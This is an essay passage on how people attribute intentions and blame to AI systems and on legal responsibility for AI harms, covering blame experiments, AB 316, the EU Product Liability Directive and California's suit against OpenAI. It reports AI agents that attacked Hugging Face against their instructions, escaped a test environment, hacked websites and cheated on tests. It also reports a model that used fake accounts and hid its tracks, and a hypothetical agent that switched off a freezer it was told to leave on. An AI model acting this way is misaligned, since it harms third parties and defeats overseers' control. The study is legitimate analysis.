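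Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison, because their governments rely less on taxing people's work. Some of these governments have largely ignored their citizens, but Norway's has not. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and its example suggests that citizens' deliberate influence can survive when a government no longer needs their taxes. But Norway still needs people to run its ministries, teach in its schools and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that could do without people in those jobs too.

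## Surveys on how people attribute goals and blame to machines

People can pick up goals from machines, and they can also attribute goals to machines that may not have them. Surveys measure only these attributions. Even if nine in ten people thought that chatbots had intentions, that would be weak evidence about whether they do. These opinions still matter because voters, jurors and journalists rely on them when a machine does harm.

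### Saying that a machine has intentions

In September 2025, the polling company Verasight asked Americans whether they believed their main AI assistant "has intentions". Thirty-seven percent said it probably or definitely does, 47% said it probably or definitely doesn't, and 16% weren't sure. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* presents these as the views of Americans in general, from a survey of 1,519 adults. But only 353 people answered this question, so each figure has a margin of error of 6.8 points, and the gap between the 37% and the 47% could be due to chance.

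Those 353 people may also be unusual. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment to it* reports another question from the same survey, with the same number of respondents, and describes them as people who use AI for their mental health. People who confide in a chatbot may be more likely than most to attribute intentions to it, although about 40% of this group felt no attachment to their assistant.

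The question is also vague. A woman who thinks her assistant intends to answer her and a man who thinks his is scheming to keep him talking could both reply "definitely", although only the man has in mind a goal that he didn't assign.

Surveys about consciousness can give higher figures. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found in 2024 that about two-thirds of 300 people attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. In TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious*, Colombatto suggests that conversation alone can lead people to see a mind in something that works very differently from them. But people can easily agree that a machine has "some" consciousness, and being conscious isn't the same as having a goal.

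People may also talk about a machine's wishes without believing in them, as drivers do when they say that the satnav wants them to turn left. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that someone can use beliefs and desires to predict a robot, as Dennett recommended, without thinking that the robot really has them. Few researchers who study how people deal with robots have set out to ask whether people believe in the mental states they attribute. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 studies on the broader topic in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, but these studies described and measured the phenomenon in very different ways.

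*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) lists at least ten attitudes that could lie behind such an answer, and notes that some answers may simply be careless. It suggests checking whether a person draws further conclusions from what she said, and whether she maintains it when shown evidence against it. Suppose she says that her robot vacuum cleaner wants to avoid the stairs, and an engineer explains that its wheels reverse whenever a sensor detects a drop. If she was only using a convenient phrase, she has no belief about what the vacuum wants to give up.

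### Blame and autonomy

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people in Britain and America a story about an AI that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. They varied how much of the plan came from the AI's user, Henry Brown, who hoped to pay for a political campaign. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

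| What Brown does | What the AI does | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the AI to make money by hacking the bank | Carries out the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Tells the AI to make money quickly | Decides to hack the bank | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Mentions that he needs money for his campaign | Decides to seek influence, and hacks the bank to get money for it | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The AI attacks the bank in every version, but people blamed it much more when the attack was its own idea. Whether the AI had chosen only the means or also the goal made no further difference to their ratings, although philosophers have argued for decades over whether a machine could choose its own goal.

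Brown's rating is odd too, since he got as much blame for talking about his campaign as for asking the AI to make money. His average was near 50, but people probably disagreed a lot. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same story, in which Brown asked only for money, his ratings had a standard deviation of 35 points, so some people must have blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a man to make money and he decided to hack the bank. The man's blame averaged about 94, some 20 points more than an AI got for the same decision. But people aren't always more lenient towards machines. For *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people each read six stories about crashes, and those who read about self-driving cars blamed the car more than the others blamed human drivers for the same mistakes. *Low-rank human-like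 agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites results in both directions. Perhaps people forgive a human driver for a lapse they think a machine should never have, but more readily see a man as having the malice to rob a bank.

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* summarises work by Kim and Hinds, who found that people gave an autonomous robot more of the blame or credit for a task, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

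Few of these experiments include an employer, but *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* let respondents hold the hospital responsible for harm to a patient. When the surgeon made the decisions, 48.9% of answers named the surgeon. When a robot malfunctioned while carrying out the surgeon's plan, 63.4% named its manufacturer, perhaps more because of the malfunction than because of the robot's autonomy. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, opinion split, but the surgeon was still the most common answer at 39.5%, followed by the manufacturer at 25.1% and the hospital at 21.3%.

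### Whether blaming the machine lets people off

The surgical figures can't show whether blaming one party reduces the blame on another, because respondents who chose the hospital could not also choose the surgeon. Rating each party on a separate scale can show this. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, the two ratings added up to 134 when Brown ordered the hack and 123 when he only asked for money, so participants were not dividing up a fixed amount of blame. Brown's rating was 37 points lower in the second case, and the AI's was 26 points higher. But he had also done less wrong then, which could explain his lower rating without any blame having moved to the AI.

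A better test is to keep Brown's request the same and change something else, as Carro and Lagnado did in later experiments. In one, they divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown still asked only for money, but his blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2, while the model got 69.9 and the tool 79.3. In another, they added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Brown's blame fell again, even though he now also left the AI unsupervised, while the AI's ratings hardly changed. Participants in these later experiments were about eight years older on average than those in the original one and may simply have been more lenient towards users, though they were not noticeably more lenient towards the AI.

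So blame for a machine seems partly to replace blame for its user and partly to add to the total. Minjoo Joo's 2024 study, which Carro and Lagnado cite, similarly found that the more mind people saw in an AI, the more they blamed it and the less they held the human accountable. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people may judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if that person delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. The delegators in that experiment didn't exploit this, but Köbis and colleagues later found that people were more willing to cheat when a machine did the reporting.

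Developers seem to escape less blame than users. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the developer about equally harshly whether Brown had ordered the hack or the AI had thought of it. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against philosophers' worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous machine does. But the result shows only that people blame someone, possibly the wrong party.

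### The person nearest the machine

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, thinks that people often blame the wrong party. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators could not directly read the water level they needed and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los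 Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

Elish saw a similar pattern in 2018, when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and reporters soon focused on her. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

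Operators don't always take the blame. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

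Her evidence consists of accident histories and press coverage, mostly American, and she chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame or how many readers agreed with the headlines. They suggest a reason why Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI so much. Those participants read as fact that the AI had decided on its own to hack the bank, whereas the first reports on Three Mile Island relied on press releases from the plant's management and from officials. Brown was also a customer, but the safety driver in Arizona was there to step in as part of the job.

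### The argument over "rogue"

OpenAI's agents had no operator beside them when they attacked Hugging Face, and many headlines said that they had "gone rogue". Critics of this coverage fear the reverse of Elish's crumple zone, where the machine absorbs blame that belongs to the company. A law and ethics scholar objects in *The 'War Games' Problem* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) that "rogue" makes it sound as if the companies could have done little. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes a similar complaint about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described the agents as civilisations and compared one to Alexander the Great. She thinks readers of such a story will overlook that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

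Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, adds that the word "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something forbidden. He was writing about other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents resorted to hacking when they had trouble collecting data from websites. He saw no sign that anyone had told them not to. His point is weaker for the Hugging Face attack because those agents went against their instructions.

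In September 2026 the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) passes on the AP's advice to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Reporters have made at least one mistake by treating a chatbot as a spokesman. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 several news outlets reported that xAI was fixing its safeguards after its chatbot, Grok, had made sexualised images of young girls. Their source was a post Grok generated when a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". xAI itself had announced nothing, but readers came away thinking that it had accepted responsibility.

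On the other side, the software engineer Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that describing agents in human terms lets people predict what they do. He says the agents' sacrifices, division of labour and refusals during the attack are what one would expect from something broadly like a person, whereas someone who thinks of the agents as mere programs needs a new explanation for each. He compares such descriptions to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which doesn't imply that a company has feelings.

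This is Dennett's intentional stance again, and a good reason not to ban words like "persuade" and "refuse". But it is easier to fit a description to events afterwards than to predict them. A gang of 700 people would probably include some freeloaders and perhaps an informer, but the agents seem to have included neither.

Careful wording can also make something new sound routine. In August 2026, according to Anadolu, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had used fake accounts resembling real people to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks, and had then tried to hide its tracks. The institute had not previously seen such clear autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting. A reporter could truthfully write that the software had produced unexpected network activity, but this would leave out its attempt to avoid detection. A reporter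 could include that attempt without calling the model a rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), an article about researchers worried enough to call for a slowdown, dismisses the word as clickbait.

Both sides assume that wording influences readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version, for example, mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

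For the two technologies together, the results favoured little or no effect of wording on how people ranked the user, the developer or the AI. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on the developer's rank but were inconclusive about the user and the AI. Another group read articles about the dangers of AI and then thought less of its effect on society and of safety testing, so one sitting can change some opinions. But even these articles had little or no effect on how people ranked users and developers, which suggests that such rankings may be hard to change with any short text. Hou and colleagues note that wording could have a larger effect on people who encounter it every day for years.

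No published experiment seems to have tested "rogue". The word might have a stronger effect than "think" because it also implies that the company had lost control. Researchers could give people the same account of the Hugging Face attack, with "went rogue" in one version and "attacked a target outside their task" in the other, and ask them to rate OpenAI and the agents on separate scales. Half the readers of each version should also learn about the warning signs Olson mentions. Carro and Lagnado's participants saw the developer as a major cause of the bank hack once they knew it had skipped its tests. If people reading about the Hugging Face attack reacted the same way, a newspaper could do more to excuse OpenAI by leaving out the warning signs than by calling its agents rogue.

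## Arguments, laws and lawsuits on who is responsible

When a machine does harm, people nearly always blame somebody, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves it. In his view, people can justly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have known how it would behave. The makers of an ordinary machine usually meet both conditions, because they decided how it would work. But the makers of a learning machine don't write the rules it ends up following and can't predict all of them, and its users usually know even less. It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for the things it does that nobody could control or foresee. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that the usual ideas about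 responsibility can't close.

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that delivers medicines and learns its own routes. Its makers rewarded fast deliveries. The robot learns to get through crowded corridors by nudging people aside, and it knocks down an elderly patient. No engineer programmed it to push anyone, and the nurse who sent it to the ward had no reason to expect that it would. Matthias's argument applies equally if pushing is only a habit, since habits can be unpredictable too. But a goal that nobody assigned can make the problem worse. If the robot has the goal of clearing its path and its makers stop it from pushing, it may start using its alarm to scare people out of the way.

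### Replies to Matthias

The robot's makers did control whether to release it. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car by the time he hits someone, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. The makers could also have foreseen that a heavy machine rewarded for speed might hurt somebody, even if they couldn't have foreseen that it would knock down this patient in this corridor. We don't normally require more foresight than that to blame someone. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame even if he doesn't know which child will pick it up.

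This reply works only if releasing the machine was a mistake. If a program misses 2 cancers in every 100 and doctors miss 5, its makers are right to release it, even though they know it will miss some and can't tell which. But it may miss a cancer that a doctor would have caught, and then a patient suffers although nobody did anything wrong. We could call this a responsibility gap, or bad luck, like a rare reaction to a good vaccine. Many countries compensate people for such reactions without blaming anyone.

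In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi discusses harms that many people cause together through actions that are harmless, or nearly so, by themselves. He proposes that everyone who contributed to such a harm should by default be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. If they all know this in advance, each has a reason to pay attention to what the others are doing. Under this rule, the robot's makers, the hospital and the supplier of the training software would all be responsible for the patient's fall. This would probably make them more careful, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame, and Matthias worried about whether holding them responsible would be just.

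Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that the single gap is really several. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they distinguish cases where:

- nobody is to blame for a harm;
- the people involved can't explain to one another what happened and why;
- officials can't explain a decision to the public;
- the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm.

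A robot that kept a readable record of its reasons would help with the second and third of these, though it wouldn't make anyone guilty. Clear instructions about who has to watch the robot would help with the fourth. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that any single remedy is enough. They recommend designing the machine and the organisation around it so that together they respond to the right human reasons, and so that somebody understands both what the machine can do and their own responsibility for it.

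Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility has always been flexible and takes several forms, so when one doesn't fit, another usually will. We might not blame an engineer for the patient's fall, but we can still demand an explanation from her and correct the robot. Tigard is right that we could still do plenty after the accident. But if the patient's daughter wants somebody to admit wronging her mother, retraining the robot won't satisfy her. Matthias could accept Tigard's points about our other responses and still maintain that in some cases nobody is to blame.

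### Holding the machine itself responsible

Companies do things that none of their members intended, and we hold the companies responsible as well as the people in them. Christian List, who argues that organised groups can have goals of their own, thinks we might one day hold some AI systems responsible too, if they could understand that a choice mattered morally, judge the options and control which one they took. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems meet this standard or somebody has arranged to take on liability for them.

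The obvious objection is that a machine, unlike a company, can't pay for the harm it does. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a Californian group that campaigned for a law on AI and liability, makes this point in *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the state's governor, noting that AI has no bank account or liability insurance. We could give it both, but its makers would decide how much money to put in the account. They would have a reason to put in very little, as some businesses do when they set up a subsidiary for risky work. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for Californian senators on that law, quotes a legal scholar's warning that making AIs legal persons might let the people who profit from them escape liability.

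Punishing a machine is harder still. A fine deters a company because its owners want to keep their money. Switching off the hospital robot would stop it from pushing people, but the threat of being switched off would deter it, or other robots like it, only if they understood the threat and wanted to stay on. So the argument that a machine can't be punished is strongest for machines without goals. A machine with goals could probably be deterred, though it would also have a reason to hide what it had done.

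Making a machine a legal person may be unnecessary. In a white paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Stanford separate the question of whether something is a legal person from how courts assign intent. Courts already infer intent from what people do, and they attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI agent's behaviour as intentional for a particular purpose and then attribute it to the people or companies behind the agent, rather than to the agent itself.

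They propose five factors for deciding when to do this: how far the system went beyond what a person told it to do, whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles, whether it encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was used. No court has adopted these factors as a test. Under them, evidence that an agent had formed a goal by itself would make it easier to find intent, and the humans behind the agent might then have to answer for that intent.

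This seems reasonable when a company has to pay for damage, but much less so in a criminal trial. Bird learned only afterwards that his agent had cancelled a stranger's Pilates booking. If a court attributed the agent's knowledge to him, it could convict him on the basis of knowledge he didn't have. It may be right that nobody is convicted in such a case, even if somebody still has to make up for the stranger's lost booking.

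### Does it matter where the goal came from?

Samuel thought that a machine's intentions were really its programmer's. But even if a machine didn't originate its goal, its maker isn't necessarily responsible for what it does, because the goal may have come from somebody else. If a thief tricks a well-protected AI agent into emptying an old man's bank account, the thief is much more to blame than the company that made the agent. Makers may not be responsible even when they did assign the goal. If a vandal removes the barrier at the top of a staircase, and a hospital robot falls on someone while delivering medicines exactly as intended, the vandal is to blame.

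It is also wrong to infer that a maker isn't responsible if the machine did originate the goal. Suppose a delivery driver speeds to get home for a football match and hits a cyclist. His employer didn't give him that goal and may have forbidden him to speed, but will usually have to compensate the cyclist because the driver was doing his job at the time. The driver's own goals matter only if they take him away from the job altogether. An English judge said in 1834 that an employer wasn't liable when a servant was on "a frolic of his own", and courts might well say this of a driver who abandoned his deliveries and drove to the stadium.

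An AI company could try a similar argument if its agents stopped working on their tasks and started helping one another, as some of OpenAI's did in July 2026. But under the rule about frolics, the cyclist can still sue the driver, whereas the agents' victim would have nobody to sue if a court excused the company.

Animals are perhaps a closer comparison. A dog that bites a postman has a goal that its owner didn't give it and doesn't want it to have. The Children's Advocacy Institute points out that a careless owner of a dangerous dog can't shift the blame to the dog. Californian law is stricter than this comparison suggests, because the owner generally has to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a briefing by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists dangerous animals among the cases of strict liability, in which a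 victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant intended the harm or was careless.

The driver's employer may have to pay even if it did everything right, so having to pay isn't the same as being to blame. But we also blame people for harm that starts with someone else's goal. If the dog's owner knew it was savage and let it run loose in a park, he is to blame for the bite, even though the goal was the dog's. His blame depends on what he knew and what he could have done about it.

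### A defence that California has ruled out

The Children's Advocacy Institute campaigned for the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, which came into force on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the person suing can't argue in defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The rest of the law defines artificial intelligence and lists what defendants may still argue, including that they didn't cause the harm, that it wasn't foreseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

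The Senate briefing found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. Its main example of an attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about flights to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount for bereaved passengers afterwards. But passengers had to apply before they flew, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including fees.

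The Assembly committee's longer quotation shows that the tribunal, not Air Canada, described the airline's argument as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. News reports often attribute that claim to Air Canada itself. The airline had denied that it was liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and the tribunal wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The case shows that companies may try to deny responsibility for their software, but it has little to do with unassigned goals. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, as a badly edited web page could have, and nothing suggests that it was trying to achieve anything by it.

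AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. In an ordinary negligence case, according to the California Legislature, a plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the damage. The link between the breach and the damage must be close enough to count legally, which usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm.

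The Assembly committee's briefing from May 2025 quotes colleagues who expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude relevant evidence, and in September the Senate added a list of arguments that defendants can still make. The hospital robot's makers therefore can't defend themselves by saying that the robot decided to push people, but they can say that no reasonable engineer would have expected it to. In terms of Matthias's two conditions, AB 316 mostly stops defendants from arguing that they lacked control over the machine, but still lets them argue that they couldn't have foreseen what it would do.

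### Defective products in Europe

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its *Product Liability Directive* (2024) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

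That comes close to answering Matthias directly, at least on who pays. The patient in the corridor could claim against the robot's manufacturer even if every engineer had been careful. If the technology was so complicated that she had great difficulty proving the defect, a court could presume it once she showed that it was likely. The manufacturer could still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. A patient whose cancer the good diagnostic program missed might get nothing, because people aren't entitled to expect a program that never misses a cancer.

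The directive also allows only individuals to claim, mainly for death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. As a company, Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI, even if the attack had happened in Europe after the directive began to apply.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and might take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. It alleges that OpenAI nevertheless removed safeguards for testing, used an environment that the models could escape from, and "ignored or missed" signs that they had already escaped.

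Matthias treated unpredictable behaviour as a reason to excuse the makers, but California argues that OpenAI should have taken more care because it knew the behaviour was unpredictable. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular if it can show that OpenAI should have expected its agents to attack somebody. OpenAI might reply that it could foresee one agent cheating on its own test, but not hundreds of agents organising themselves. The strength of that reply will depend on what OpenAI's staff had seen before July.

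International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the complaint's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents get into other people's systems. The charge of misleading people doesn't depend on where the agents' goals came from, because if OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was false regardless.

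The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. An attack on one company would not fit that definition well, which may be why the complaint says so much about other targets, including a foreign government's health data, and about possible future harm to anyone who relies on the internet. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have done no harm outside OpenAI, so they were not necessarily all attacks.

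California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The orders would probably matter more than the fines to a company of OpenAI's size, unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

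OpenAI answered that the lawsuit seems to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab." This may help it argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it could also help California, because a problem every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. OpenAI also listed steps it had taken since July, including publishing two reports and strengthening its safeguards. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman denies that the company stonewalled the state's investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe.

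The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that its agents took actions "no human directed". Even if that is true, it wouldn't be much of a defence, because California is suing over what people at OpenAI did, such as deciding how to test the models and what to tell the public. No court had ruled on any of the claims by mid-November. The law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the case might be useful even before a judgment, because it could force OpenAI to hand over evidence about what happened, though a settlement could prevent this.

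Prosecuting somebody would be harder. The main federal law against hacking generally requires that a person intended to get into a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. In October, two senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to deal with such cases. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, the bill could make the companies that build and run agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something.

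### Dividing up one loss

Hugging Face's attackers all came from one company, but responsibility is harder to divide when a goal passes between companies. Suppose Rosa, who runs a bakery in California, asks her AI assistant to cut her electricity bill by a fifth without switching off anything her neighbours use. The assistant passes the job to a second company's agent, which manages power for the whole building, but tells it only to cut the load on Rosa's meter by a fifth. Yusuf, the fishmonger next door, has a freezer on the same meter. The energy agent switches it off overnight, and $20,000 worth of fish spoils. The freezer had an alarm, but Yusuf had ignored its low-battery warning for weeks.

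Rosa assigned the goal of lowering the bill, and the assistant turned it into the goal of lowering the load. The energy agent by itself formed the instrumental goal of switching off the freezer, which Rosa had expressly ruled out. But to divide up the loss, a court would need to know what each party could have foreseen and prevented.

| Party | What it could foresee | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
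| Rosa | That an agent might switch off the wrong thing, which she warned it about | Little, unless the assistant offered to show her each change first |
| The assistant's maker | That its assistant sometimes drops conditions when it passes on a task | Make it pass on the user's conditions in full |
| The energy company | That an agent told to cut the load might switch off a freezer | Make it ask the owner before cutting power to a freezer |
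| Yusuf | That his freezer might lose power for some reason | Replace the battery |

The energy company can't predict which request will ruin somebody's stock, but it can estimate how often this will happen. If it handles 100,000 requests a year and one in 20,000 ends with a thawed freezer, it should expect five accidents a year, costing $100,000 in total if each loss is as large as Yusuf's. If it could prevent them by spending $10,000 a year on a rule about freezers, a court would probably find that it was careless not to.

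The court might put 60% of the fault on the energy company, 30% on the assistant's maker, 10% on Yusuf and none on Rosa. Yusuf would then recover $18,000, of which the energy company should pay $12,000 and the assistant's maker $6,000. In California, each defendant who shares the blame for a financial loss like this is liable to the victim for all of it except the victim's own share. So if the energy company went bankrupt, Yusuf could collect the full $18,000 from the assistant's maker.

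AB 316 would prevent either company from arguing that its agent had acted on its own. The energy company could still argue that the assistant's maker was partly at fault, since the law allows evidence about any other "person or entity". But the company presumably couldn't assign any of the fault to the assistant itself.

The companies' contracts might then shift some of the cost. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If Rosa had accepted such terms, the assistant's maker might try to recover its $6,000 from her, although she did less wrong than anyone else. The terms wouldn't stop Yusuf from suing the maker, because he never agreed to them.

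Now suppose that the assistant passed on Rosa's condition, and the energy agent did check what it was switching off, but an old wiring plan listed the freezer as one of Rosa's lamps. If nobody had reason to doubt the plan, Rosa and both companies could show that they had taken reasonable care, and Yusuf would probably recover nothing from them under ordinary negligence law. The European directive wouldn't help him either, even if his shop were in Lisbon, because he kept the fish for his business. He would have to rely on his own insurance, if it covered the loss.
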